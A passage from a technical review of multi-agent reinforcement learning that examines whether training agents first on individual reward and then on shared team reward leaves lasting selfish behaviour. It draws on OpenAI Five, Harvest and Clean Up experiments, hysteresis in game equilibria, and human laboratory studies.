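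*Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) also found an advantage in adjustable weights. It trained several specialised agents on a mixture of local rewards for their own tasks and a global reward for the joint result. The mixture worked better than either reward alone, and weights that adapted to each agent's contribution worked better than fixed ones. The agents had no reason to exploit one another, so the benefit came from clearer feedback rather than from overcoming a temptation to defect.

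### Why designers begin with individual reward

Clearer feedback is also the main reason for starting with individual reward. When a team of five scores a point, each member has to work out whether its own actions helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that a team score "does not tell a PPO actor which of its own actions to reinforce" (PPO is a widely used learning algorithm).

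A simplified calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose an action slightly raises an agent's own reward, while all the agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount. Compared with individual reward, the number of samples the agent needs to detect the effect grows by a factor of

1 + ((1 − s)/s)² / (n − 1)

Under a team reward, s = 1/n, so this equals n. An agent in a team of five therefore needs five times as much experience to learn the same fact about its own actions.

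*COSAC* (2026) provides some evidence that the problem grows as rewards depend more on the joint result. Groups of language-model agents answered multiple-choice questions under three rewards: the average correctness of the members, whether the group agreed on the right answer, and an equal blend of the two. A method that estimates each agent's contribution beat the alternatives under all three, and its lead was largest when only correct agreement counted. The experiment used just ten questions, and no agent had a strictly individual reward, since even the first reward was averaged over the group.

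Individual reward gives an agent a clearer signal only about how its actions affect its own results. In Clean Up, an agent on individual reward gets no direct feedback that cleaning is useful, but shared rewards can provide it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) uses a kitchen game in which one chef supplies ingredients and the other cooks them. When the cook places an ingredient, the cook receives 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5 (s = 0.75), so the supplier also gains from the cook's progress. A control version keeps the team's total the same but gives all 6 points to the cook.

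A team reward lets idle agents benefit from the others' work, and it can also teach some agents to do nothing. If a less skilled agent gets in its teammates' way, the team's reward is lower when that agent acts than when it stands still, so training may teach it to stand still.

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents on collective reward and got very unequal results. Each agent received its own reward plus η times the sum of the others' rewards, with η ranging from 0 to 2. The best value in both Harvest and Clean Up was 0.85, which corresponds to s ≈ 0.23, close to the value of 0.2 for team reward. Total returns rose, as expected. But in Clean Up, every group that scored more than 20 points in total, a low threshold given that the best earlier result was 275, had at least one agent that scored zero or less. Jaques and colleagues concluded that groups trained this way settle into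 arrangements in which some agents never receive any reward.

An agent that collects no apples may be spending all its time cleaning rather than sitting idle. Non-participation was clearer in Harvest, where one agent in some runs never learned to collect apples. The collective return rose in those runs because one fewer agent was depleting the apples, and the researchers excluded them from their main results.

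### Teams that start with collective reward

Solving the credit assignment problem doesn't always require an individual phase. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of language-model agents on a collective reward alone. Each team had a chief executive and up to eight specialists, which shared one network, and every member's actions all received the same credit for the team's result. The average score on 16 tests outside the training set rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent over 200 training steps. The paper also cites earlier work in cooperative games, where agents trained on team reward alone performed as well as those trained with methods designed for credit assignment.

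*s³* (2026) also gives every action a team takes the same credit. Several independent teams attempt the same problem, and actions become more likely if their team did better than the others. Over many teams, this separates the effects of useful and useless actions without estimating who contributed what.

These teams differ from agents in Harvest or Clean Up in two ways that make collective reward easier to use. Their members work towards a single shared result, so they have no competing rewards. They also start from a language model that already has many of the skills it needs, whereas a game-playing agent usually starts from random weights and has to learn even how to move. The argument for an early individual phase is strongest when agents still have to learn basic skills.

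### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the Dota 2 world champions, had to learn the basics from nothing. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base, and heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience. Five copies of one network control the five heroes on a team. Berner and colleagues mixed the heroes' rewards with a weight τ, which they named team spirit:

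r<sub>i</sub> = (1 − τ)·ρ<sub>i</sub> + τ·ρ̄

where ρ<sub>i</sub> is the hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the average for the team. Since the average includes the hero's own reward, s = 1 − 0.8τ. The last column applies the simplified calculation above.

| Team spirit (τ) | Self-interest (s) | Experience needed, relative to τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
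| 1 | 0.2 | 5 |

In the main ten-month run, Berner and colleagues raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0. They later trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch and raised its team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 over one to two days, starting on day 13. They planned to continue to 1.0, but Rerun matched the original system's skill first. According to OpenAI (2018), team spirit in an earlier version of OpenAI Five went from 0 to 1.

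Berner and colleagues wanted team spirit to end at 1 because the goal was for the whole team to win. They started it lower to reduce the noise in early weight updates, so that heroes would get clearer feedback while learning to fight. In the simplified calculation, most of the added noise comes as team spirit rises from 0.8 to 1. These figures are only a rough guide because teammates fight side by side, so their rewards are not independent.

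Even at the start, the heroes shared some rewards whatever the value of τ, including those for winning the game and destroying enemy buildings. Team spirit mostly redistributed rewards for gold, experience and a hero's own health and survival. Press reports from the time describe early agents stealing kills from teammates, which makes sense when a kill brings gold and experience to the hero that gets it. According to those reports, the agents started fighting as a team soon after OpenAI raised team spirit.

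Berner and colleagues also compared different levels of team spirit in early training. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a scripted program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Agents with team spirit 0 learned fastest up to a score of about 125, but those at 0.3 and 0.5 quickly overtook them. Agents at 0.5 were the fastest to reach scores of 150 and 175. The comparison stopped too early to test the researchers' expectation that 1.0 would be best later in training. It supports starting with a low value, but it can't show whether doing so changes the finished agents.

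### Evidence for and against lasting harm

OpenAI Five is good evidence that an early phase of individual reward teaches useful skills and does no lasting damage. It won its match against the champions 2–0 and then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 public games. After playing against the 2018 version, the commentator Blitz compared it to "five selfless players". According to OpenAI, people who later played on mixed teams said they felt supported by their bot teammates, even though the bots had trained only with copies of themselves. If stealing kills had become a fixed habit, human teammates would probably have noticed.

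However, none of this tests whether early selfish incentives leave a trace. Berner and colleagues don't report a full-length run with team spirit at 1 from the beginning, or a count of stolen kills before and after the ramp. Such a count would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI Five learned to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. A hero that takes a kill from a weaker teammate may therefore be serving the team.

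Agents with similar final scores can also differ greatly in how much they cooperate. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) trained agents to work with unfamiliar partners, some on the task reward alone and others with a bonus for actions that helped a partner do its part. Only the agents with the bonus became steadily more cooperative during training, yet the two groups did about equally well on the task. A win rate could therefore fail to reveal leftover selfishness, particularly in a team strong enough to win despite it.

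Dota 2 is also a weak test for lasting effects of selfish incentives, because the heroes on a team win or lose together. A hero that takes a kill from a teammate still benefits when its teammates do well, whereas a selfish agent in Harvest can earn more reward while the others earn little. Even if the individual phase left no trace in OpenAI Five, it could still leave one in a game with stronger incentives to defect.

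Parts of the OpenAI project did show effects of training history. The researchers briefly chose team spirit at random in each game and gave the agents its value through 128 learned numbers. They abandoned the idea but left the numbers in the network because they couldn't easily remove them. A team member later discovered that setting all 128 to zero made the system win about 55 per cent of its games against the unmodified version. Training had not produced this improvement, probably because it barely changed the detailed reward that the agents were learning from. Nobody knows why zero worked better. The numbers were left over from an old reward schedule and made the system slightly weaker, but nothing links them to selfish play.

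The order of training also mattered for Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and can be picked up by any ally or enemy. In the main run, the researchers introduced it only after team spirit had reached 1, and it caused no trouble. In Rerun, where it was available from the start, agents that began using it became weaker, then improved again when the researchers banned it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too erratic to predict when team spirit was lower. If so, the same experience can affect agents differently depending on whether it comes before or after the move to team reward.

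Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against the original system, using about a fifth of the computation. Berner and colleagues concluded that repeatedly modifying and retraining one network had left it weaker than a network trained from scratch could become. Both systems started with team spirit at 0.3, so the early individual phase can't explain the difference. But the result shows that a network's history can hold back its final performance, even after months of further training.

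Early training can also reduce cooperation later. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), some groups of language-model agents played a series of simpler games before a final game in which they could contribute to the group. Groups with no preparation earned an average of 211.7 tokens in the final game, while those that had played the full series earned 153.6 and their cooperation collapsed sooner. The study varied the sequence of games and did not switch agents from individual to collective reward, so it is only an analogy for that switch.

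Willis and colleagues come closer to testing the starting point. They first trained agents alone in Harvest and Clean Up, so the agents could learn to play without anyone to exploit. They then grouped the agents and trained each group at a fixed value of s. Groups did not learn to cooperate at s = 1, but they did under team reward. They also learned to cooperate at a threshold value that Willis and colleagues had estimated for each game, where agents keep more of their own reward than under team reward. Slightly above the threshold, groups still learned to cooperate, but more slowly.

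All these groups started from the same individually trained policies, so the experiment doesn't include agents with team reward from the beginning. It does suggest that designers can train agents alone to collect apples without also training them to compete for them. Willis and colleagues expect such agents to reach cooperation more easily than a group that has already settled into mutual defection. They also suggest that stopping the schedule at the threshold, instead of continuing to full team reward, could make credit assignment easier and leave fewer agents idle.

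## What counts as a lasting trace and how to test for one

A selfish phase has left a trace if agents that went through it still differ from agents that never did after both groups have had the same collective training. Observing only the agents that had the selfish phase can't show this, because an agent that strips an apple patch bare after the switch may have learned to do so from team reward itself, as Wei and colleagues' pair of agents did.

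Generous behaviour is just as hard to interpret, because agents can learn it from a purely individual reward. Willis and colleagues trained every agent on such a reward in a game with red and green mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points divided among all five players, so the eater gets only 0.4, but eating it makes more green ones grow. Agents that started alone and gained companions one at a time learned to favour green, because the others would later eat the extra green mushrooms and everyone would share the points. Agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost only red ones.

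In Clean Up, even the agents that Willis and colleagues classed as defectors usually cleaned the river, but they let it get dirtier first. An experimenter using this game would have to record when each agent starts cleaning, not only whether it cleans.

### The basic experiment

A test for a trace has four steps:

1. Copy one starting network, so that both groups begin with the same weights.
2. Train one group on individual reward and the other on collective reward, in the same game and for the same number of steps.
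3. Train both groups on collective reward for equally long, with the same learning settings.
4. Stop all learning and compare the groups in the same test games. Then repeat everything from new starting networks.

Agents in a group adapt to one another, so seven agents that trained together count as one observation, not seven.

In a game, the experimenter can give every group the same rules in the collective phase, but not the same experience. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, whereas an image classifier can be trained on the same pictures whatever it learned before. For example, a group that keeps stripping the field gets little practice at harvesting a full one. This difference in experience is one way a trace could last, so the experimenter should record it rather than try to remove it.

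### Matching the amount of training

Suppose the selfish phase and the collective phase each last 10 million steps. The possible comparison groups differ in how much training they get:

| Group | Early phase (million steps) | Collective reward (million steps) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish first | 10, individual reward | 10 | 20 |
| Collective throughout | none | 20 | 20 |
| Random start | none | 10 | 10 |
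| Solo first | 10, playing alone | 10 | 20 |

Agents that train only on collective reward can match the selfish-first agents' total training or their collective training, but not both. If the selfish-first agents cooperate less than the collective-throughout agents, they may have had less practice with collective reward. If the selfish-first agents do better than the random-start agents, the extra 10 million steps may have taught them to move around and find apples. It would be stronger evidence of a lasting trace if the selfish-first agents cooperated less than the random-start agents, despite having just as much collective training and more training overall.

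Whether a test finds a lasting trace can depend on the choice of control. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language, then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children who lose their birth language after adoption abroad. The switched models reached 80 per cent accuracy in the new language with 30 per cent fewer updates in that language than models trained from scratch. When the researchers held the total number of updates equal, the two kinds of model reached nearly the same accuracy, at 93.6 and 93.7 per cent.

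The solo-first group helps check whether a difference comes from the selfishness of the early phase or from having had an early phase at all. Early experience of any kind can weigh too heavily on later learning (primacy bias). Plantinga and colleagues dealt with this by training some models on a third language first. Solo training is only roughly equivalent, because it can teach restraint. Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent in their version of Harvest learned to harvest sustainably, since it alone would suffer from the loss of regrowth. If solo-first agents cooperate more, the reason may be what they learned alone rather than what the other agents learned together.

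Willis and colleagues come closest to this comparison, because they trained selfish groups as well as the groups of formerly solo agents. In Harvest, the selfish groups recovered once each agent kept 29 per cent of its own reward, with a mean group return of 540. When each agent kept 33 per cent, the mean return was only 295, and returns varied widely between runs. The formerly solo groups, however, still cooperated slightly above the threshold.

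This could be a trace of selfish training, but the selfish groups and the solo-trained agents also differed in total training and schedule. The selfish groups had played together on individual reward for about 54,000 episodes and then moved through several weaker levels of sharing, while the solo-trained agents went straight to one fixed level.

### How much difference is normal

Two groups can end up different for reasons unrelated to selfishness. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image classifier, slightly changed one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies diverge. Blending the weights of the two trained copies produced a model that performed worse than either, a sign that the copies had reached separate solutions. The same small changes had much less effect when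 made just 0.5 per cent of the way through training.

An early difference in reward comes exactly when networks are most sensitive. An experimenter therefore needs pairs of groups with the same reward history but different random seeds, which set the chance events in training. If D is the distance between two groups on some measure, the part that the selfish phase might explain is

D(selfish first, control) − D(control, another control)

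Copying the network after it has learned basic skills would probably reduce this noise, though Kwok and colleagues found that longer pre-training made some language models less stable.

Finding no significant difference is not enough to show that a trace has disappeared. In Willis and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, groups at one level of sharing earned 4,289 on average, against 4,613 at the best level. With five runs per level, this 7 per cent shortfall was not statistically significant, so a trace of that size could easily go undetected.

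A stricter approach is to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, set this limit for language models at 0.03 on a scale of how far apart two models' answers are. But models with the same history and different seeds were 0.040 apart, so even they would have failed the test. The limit has to allow for ordinary variation between runs.

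### Returns and conduct

Group return shows whether a selfish phase has made the group less productive, but it can hide how the group gets its results. Perolat and colleagues add three measures. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, so it falls when they eat everything early. Peace is the average number of agents that are in play rather than temporarily removed by a rival's beam. Equality is

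E = 1 − (Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>|) / (2n · Σ<sub>i</sub> R<sub>i</sub>)

where R<sub>i</sub> is agent i's return and n is the number of agents. If five agents earn the same, E is 1. If one takes everything, E is 0.2. The returns must be the ones the game itself gives. Under team reward every agent receives the same average to learn from, so E would equal 1 however greedy one of them was.

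Perolat and colleagues' selfish agents went through the crash and recovery described earlier. Return and sustainability ended slightly above their original levels, but peace kept falling. Anyone comparing only the returns would have seen little difference between the harmless agents at the start of training and the aggressive ones at the end.

For Clean Up, Wei and colleagues also measure how much work the group does and how evenly the agents divide it. These measures can reveal an agent that still leaves the cleaning to others after the switch, provided the control groups divide the work more evenly.

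### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together adapt to each other, which can hide a trace. For example, if every agent guards its own patch, none gets a chance to raid another's. Playing with strangers removes that protection. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) tests agents in a familiar game with partners they never met in training, and scores them on their own average return. The tests in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) typically mix these strangers with familiar partners. A search for leftover selfishness should also record what the strangers earn, because an agent can raise its score by exploiting them.

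Specialists can look selfish in such tests. If a Clean Up group relies on one full-time cleaner, as Willis and colleagues' group did, a test team that happens to exclude the cleaner might look like a team of free riders.

Agents often do badly with strangers for reasons other than early selfish training. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) found that few language-model agents in a contest performed well across different social settings. The selfish-first agents and their controls should therefore be tested with the same strangers. A useful refinement from *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) is to compare each agent's results across several kinds of partner, so that the general strength of a training run cancels out.

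### Differences inside the network

Two networks can behave alike and still process the same input differently. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used way to compare networks' representations, which are the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside them. CKA measures how consistently inputs that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other, on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (complete similarity).

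Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, used CKA to look for effects of training order. In each of 20 pairs, two image classifiers started with identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other, which 16 pairs achieved within 10,000 updates. The score for the remaining difference is

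H = 1 − (CKA<sub>1</sub> + CKA<sub>2</sub>)/2

where the two CKA values come from two of the network's inner layers. The matched pairs had a mean score of 0.139, which corresponds to an average CKA of 0.861, and gave different answers for about 3 per cent of images. Equal accuracy had concealed this disagreement, because the networks made different mistakes.

More training did not remove the difference. In a separate run with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000, although five pairs are too few to show that it was growing. The effect also appeared when both early tasks used all ten digits, upright in one and rotated 90 degrees in the other. Some of the effect may come from units that stop responding to input. With a variant that keeps such units slightly active, the score at 50,000 updates was 0.115 instead of 0.155, again in only five pairs.

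The different representations held almost the same information. Mutlu trained new output layers on the frozen networks, and the accuracy of the two histories differed by only 0.09 percentage points with 500 examples per digit and by 0.58 points with 50. Early history may therefore affect how quickly a network can learn something new more than it affects what the network can do now.

These were small digit classifiers with no rewards, no other agents and no selfish phase. Mutlu compared two training orders with each other but had no control trained on all ten digits throughout. The experiment also had no pairs with the same task order but different random seeds, so some of the 0.139 may be the ordinary divergence that Kwok and colleagues observed. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), seeds accounted for 57 to 69 per cent of the variation in measures of representation. A raw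 similarity score also depends on the size of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling which inputs go together and using the similarity that remains as the zero point.

### How quickly selfishness comes back

People often relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect psychologists call savings. To test for savings in game-playing agents, an experimenter could put both groups back on individual reward after the collective phase and count the steps until they reach a set level of selfish behaviour. This test differs from one that keeps the collective reward but makes apples scarce or defection more tempting.

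After switching to a second language, Plantinga and colleagues' speech models had lost their first almost completely. Yet they relearned it to 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it, and 12.8 per cent fewer than models that had started with a third language before switching. Comparing representations had not clearly distinguished the models that started with the first language from those that started with the third, so relearning was the more specific test.

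Zhou applied the idea to invented facts in a small language model. Some copies of the model learned a fact, others saw the same names and words without the fact, and a third group learned a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained all the copies on about 3,000 unrelated facts. The copies that had once known the fact relearned it in about 18 per cent fewer updates than a new fact needed, while those that had learned a wrong answer showed no advantage. The saving was less than one update because the facts were so easy to teach.

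The copies that had known the fact had not forgotten it entirely, so they started relearning ahead of the other copies. Zhou therefore measured how much each copy improved from its own starting level. A test of selfishness needs the same correction, because agents that are still slightly more selfish at the end of collective training will reach any fixed level of selfishness sooner.

Fast relearning could also reflect skill, because agents that once attacked their rivals can still aim the beam. A suitable control would be agents that also practised aiming early on, but at targets whose removal helped the whole group.

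## When the game itself keeps agents selfish

Selfish behaviour can outlast a change of reward even if the agents carry over only the policies they were already using. An agent's best action depends on what the others do, so if the whole group is defecting when the reward changes, each member may have a good reason to continue. We assume for now that the agents are perfect learners, meaning that each one always finds the policy that earns it the most reward given what the others are currently doing. This separates the effect from anything hidden in their networks.

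### Two thresholds

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets 0. If each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, an agent receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 5(1 − s) |
| **Defect** | 5s | 2 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 4 > 5s, or s < 0.8. Defecting is better against a defector when 2 > 5(1 − s), or s > 0.6. When s is between 0.6 and 0.8, each agent does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

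| s | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | A pair that arrives defecting | A pair that arrives cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect (5 against 4) | Defect (2 against 0) | Keeps defecting | Starts defecting |
| 0.7 | Cooperate (4 against 3.5) | Defect (2 against 1.5) | Keeps defecting | Keeps cooperating |
| 0.5 | Cooperate (4 against 2.5) | Cooperate (2.5 against 2) | Starts cooperating | Keeps cooperating |

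This is hysteresis, meaning that the outcome at a given s depends on whether the agents reached it from above or below. Suppose a designer lowers s from 1 to 0.7. The agents still defect and earn 2 each, while a pair that started on team reward and moved up to 0.7 would still cooperate and earn 4 each. More training at 0.7 would not close the gap, because no agent in either pair gains by changing alone. If the designer then moves to a full team reward, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium and the difference disappears.

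Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. In this game that level is 0.6. A looser test requires only that a good equilibrium exist, and the game passes it at 0.8. They reject this test because agents may fail to reach a good equilibrium if they expect others to behave differently, which is the situation of a pair with a selfish past.

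*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) draws the same distinction using a bonus of α times the group's total payoff. It defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which at least one equilibrium gives the highest total payoff, and notes that one could instead require this of every equilibrium. In the game above, the first threshold is 1/3 and the second is 2. Keeping a cooperative pair cooperating therefore takes an α one-sixth as large as getting a selfish pair to cooperate.

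### Which games have a gap

The two thresholds differ because defecting gains an agent 2 against a defector (2 instead of 0) but only 1 against a cooperator (5 instead of 4). In the terms used earlier, fear is stronger than greed. Where the two are equal, the thresholds coincide and the pair's history makes no difference. That is the case in the prisoner's dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, where defecting always adds exactly 1. Working out both thresholds for the three games in their paper gives:

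| Game | Lone defector, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, victim | Mutual cooperation is stable | Mutual defection is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma above | 5, 4, 2, 0 | s below 0.8 | s above 0.6 |
| Their prisoner's dilemma | 4, 3, 1, 0 | s below 0.75 | s above 0.75 |
| Stag hunt | 3, 4, 1, 0 | Every s | s above 0.67 |
| Chicken | 4, 3, 0, 1 | s below 0.67 | Never |

In the stag hunt, history matters from 0.67 up to purely individual reward. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both agents, so one of them always gives way, and above 0.67 history can still determine which one does.

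Some games leave no room for this kind of trace. Willis and colleagues describe a public fund that multiplies contributions up to a set amount by k<sub>1</sub> and anything beyond it by a lower factor, k<sub>2</sub>, then divides the result equally among n players. Giving one more dollar costs an agent s, the part of the dollar it would have kept, and brings it k/n, where k is the factor applied to that dollar. With five players and factors of 4 and 2, agents contribute nothing when s is above 0.8, the set amount when s is between 0.4 and 0.8, and everything when s is below 0.4. This calculation doesn't depend on what the others contribute, so agents would act the same at every s whether or not they had a selfish past.

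In larger groups, agents usually have to share more. When each cooperator's gift of 3 is split equally among the other players, Willis and colleagues' formula gives a self-interest level of 3/(n + 2), which is 0.75 for two agents, 0.6 for three and 0.33 for seven. It also matters who receives the shared reward. If each agent's cooperation helps only one neighbour, and each agent shares only with the neighbour that helps it, the level stays at 0.75 for any group size. Sharing equally with everyone would lower it to 0.33 for seven agents, because most of the reward would go to agents with no influence on the giver's results. A group could therefore stay selfish at s = 0.6 because the designer split the shared reward among too many agents.

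### Mutual defection under full team reward

A small change to the payoffs lets selfishness survive even a complete switch. Raise the payoff for mutual defection from 2 to 3 and leave the rest alone. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but under team reward each agent now receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5 | 3 |

Two defectors get 3 each. If only one switches to cooperation, both drop to 2.5, so neither has a reason to switch alone. Mutual cooperation is also stable, and it gives higher rewards.

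Which outcome a pair reaches depends on where it starts. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p + 2.5(1 − p) and defecting earns 2.5p + 3(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 0.25. Untrained agents that choose at random start at p = 0.5 and learn to cooperate. Agents that have just finished a selfish phase start near p = 0 and keep defecting. The two pairs have the same reward and learning rule, but the difference persists however long they train. The selfish pair keeps defecting because each agent is responding correctly to the other, not because of anything hidden in their networks.

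This game breaks a condition in Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, which requires every act of cooperation to raise the group's total. Here the total falls from 6 to 5 when the first agent cooperates, then rises to 8 when the second does. (With the original payoffs, it rises from 4 to 5 to 8.) The condition matters because each agent receives an equal share of the total under team reward. If every act of cooperation raises that total, cooperating is always the best choice and no selfish equilibrium remains. Willis and colleagues argue that games which break the condition combine a social dilemma with a separate coordination problem. This distinction is reasonable, but a designer who switches the reward has to deal with both problems and may not know beforehand which kind of game the agents are in.

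Clean Up can come close to such a game. Guo and colleagues found that in their version at least three agents must cooperate before apples grow. Their selfish groups ended with a return of 0. If such a group switched to team reward, the first one or two agents to start cleaning would produce no apples. The trap is weaker than in the table, because an agent with no apples to pick loses nothing by cleaning. Untrained groups do learn to clean under team reward, but Guo and colleagues did not switch their selfish groups to team reward, so nobody knows whether those groups would learn to clean too.

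A designer can get a pair out of the trap by temporarily sharing rewards more than a team reward does. At s = 0.3, an agent whose partner defects gets 3.5 by cooperating and still gets 3 by defecting, so both agents start cooperating. They continue when s returns to 0.5, because mutual cooperation is stable there.

### Getting out through exploration

Perfect learners never try an action that they expect to be worse. Real learning agents do, because they need to find out what their actions lead to. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, studied two agents that mostly choose the better-paying action but sometimes choose the other. A setting called temperature controls how often:

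odds of cooperating = exp(advantage of cooperating / temperature)

At a temperature near zero the agents almost always choose the better action, and at a very high temperature they choose at random.

For the game in the last table, the formula gives two defectors less than a 1 per cent chance of cooperating at a temperature of 0.1, and they stay there. As the temperature rises, each agent sees the other cooperate more often, which makes cooperation more attractive. Above about 0.14, the selfish outcome no longer exists. At 0.2, the agents end up cooperating more than 99 per cent of the time, and they keep cooperating when the temperature returns to 0.1. Yang and colleagues show the same effect in a game of their own. One agent initially chose the better equilibrium's action 5 per cent of the time, but 99.7 per cent of the time after a temporary rise in its temperature.

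*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) applies the idea to a population stuck with a wasteful technology. That technology received all the investment at first, but as the researchers raised a control setting, its share fell to 69 per cent right before the tipping point and 15 per cent immediately after it. They then set the control back to zero, and the population moved to the better technology. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) proves that changing the amount of exploration can move a group to a better or a worse equilibrium, and that the loss from a worse one has no upper limit.

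In these models, a selfish start lasts only while the agents explore too little. Ordinary exploration may not be enough to end it in Harvest. One random action is a complete act of cooperation in a two-choice game, but an agent that skips one apple by chance in Harvest has not tried restraint, which takes many steps and usually several agents before it increases rewards.

How far the selfish phase goes can also matter. In *Cooperation in changing environments*, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013) simulated 120,000 agents on a network, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and sometimes copying one that earned more. They slowly raised and lowered the temptation to defect. On random networks, cooperation followed the same path in both directions unless the population came within about 0.2 per cent of everyone defecting or everyone cooperating. When it did, cooperation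 lagged behind the change in temptation. Cooperators survived in clusters, and once almost everyone had defected, the remaining clusters were too small to grow back at the usual level of temptation. If learning agents behave similarly, a selfish phase that ends while a few still cooperate could leave no trace. However, these agents learned by imitation, and there was no lag when every agent had the same number of neighbours.

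### People in similar games

Laboratory experiments show that people can get stuck in this way, but can also escape in a way that most learning agents can't. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, put students in fixed groups of four and had each student choose high or low effort in each of 60 rounds. High effort paid off only if all four chose it, and Romero gradually changed its cost. At a cost of 0.5, each student earned $3 if everyone chose high effort. If anyone chose low effort, those who had chosen high lost $1.50 and the others earned $0.75.

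| History when the cost reached 0.5 | Rounds in which the whole group chose high effort |
|---|---|
| Cost had risen from a low level | 85% |
| Cost had risen from low to high, then fallen | 56% |
| Cost had fallen from a high level | 13% |
| Cost had fallen from high to low, then risen | 69% |

The difference between 85 and 13 per cent is the hysteresis that Romero's model predicts. The 56 per cent is more surprising. For those groups, as for the ones at 13 per cent, the cost had just fallen from a level so high that low effort was always the better choice. The model predicts that both sets of groups would then behave the same way, but the groups at 56 per cent had worked together successfully at the beginning of the session. They had also played 26 more rounds, so practice may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that people can remember a way of cooperating even after the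 game's incentives have ended it.

Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, found much less hysteresis. Seven groups of ten students first played a prisoner's dilemma, and almost all of them were soon defecting. The researchers then reduced the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, which turned the game into a stag hunt. In a single round of the new game, cooperating is worthwhile only if more than half of the others cooperate, or more than two thirds in the version with the smaller reduction. Fewer than 10 per cent had been cooperating, so students who expected the others to behave as before would have kept defecting. Instead, cooperation jumped to 90 per cent in the first round after the larger reduction and to about 70 per cent after the smaller one.

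The exception fits the calculation well. With the smaller reduction, three of the four groups started the new game with 70 to 80 per cent cooperating, above the two-thirds mark, and averaged between 78 and 91 per cent over the whole phase. The fourth started at 40 per cent and averaged 9 per cent.

Duffy and Fehr's participants saw the new payoffs on their screens, in a different colour, and knew that everyone else saw them too. Before the first round with the larger reduction, they expected 89 per cent of the others to cooperate. An agent in Harvest, however, discovers the new reward only by trying actions, while the other agents are still behaving as they did before. Learning agents may therefore get stuck in games where people would not.

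### Selfish groups in Harvest and Clean Up

Nobody can derive the thresholds for Harvest or Clean Up mathematically, so Willis and colleagues estimated them by experiment. They started with selfish agents because cooperation is hardest to reach from there. If these groups still reach cooperation at some value of s, it is probably the only outcome that attracts learners at that value. In the two-player game above, researchers using this procedure would be looking for the threshold at 0.6, not the one at 0.8.

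Each game had seven agents with separate networks. In the first phase, the researchers used individual reward and added players one at a time, training for 9,000 episodes (18 million steps) at each group size. They then lowered s in nine stages from 0.77 to 0.14, the team reward, with another 9,000 episodes per stage. They did this gradually partly so that the agents would not suddenly lose what they had learned. They repeated everything with five random seeds. The table gives mean group returns at the end of the stages around each threshold, with standard deviations in brackets.

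| s | Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 (504) |

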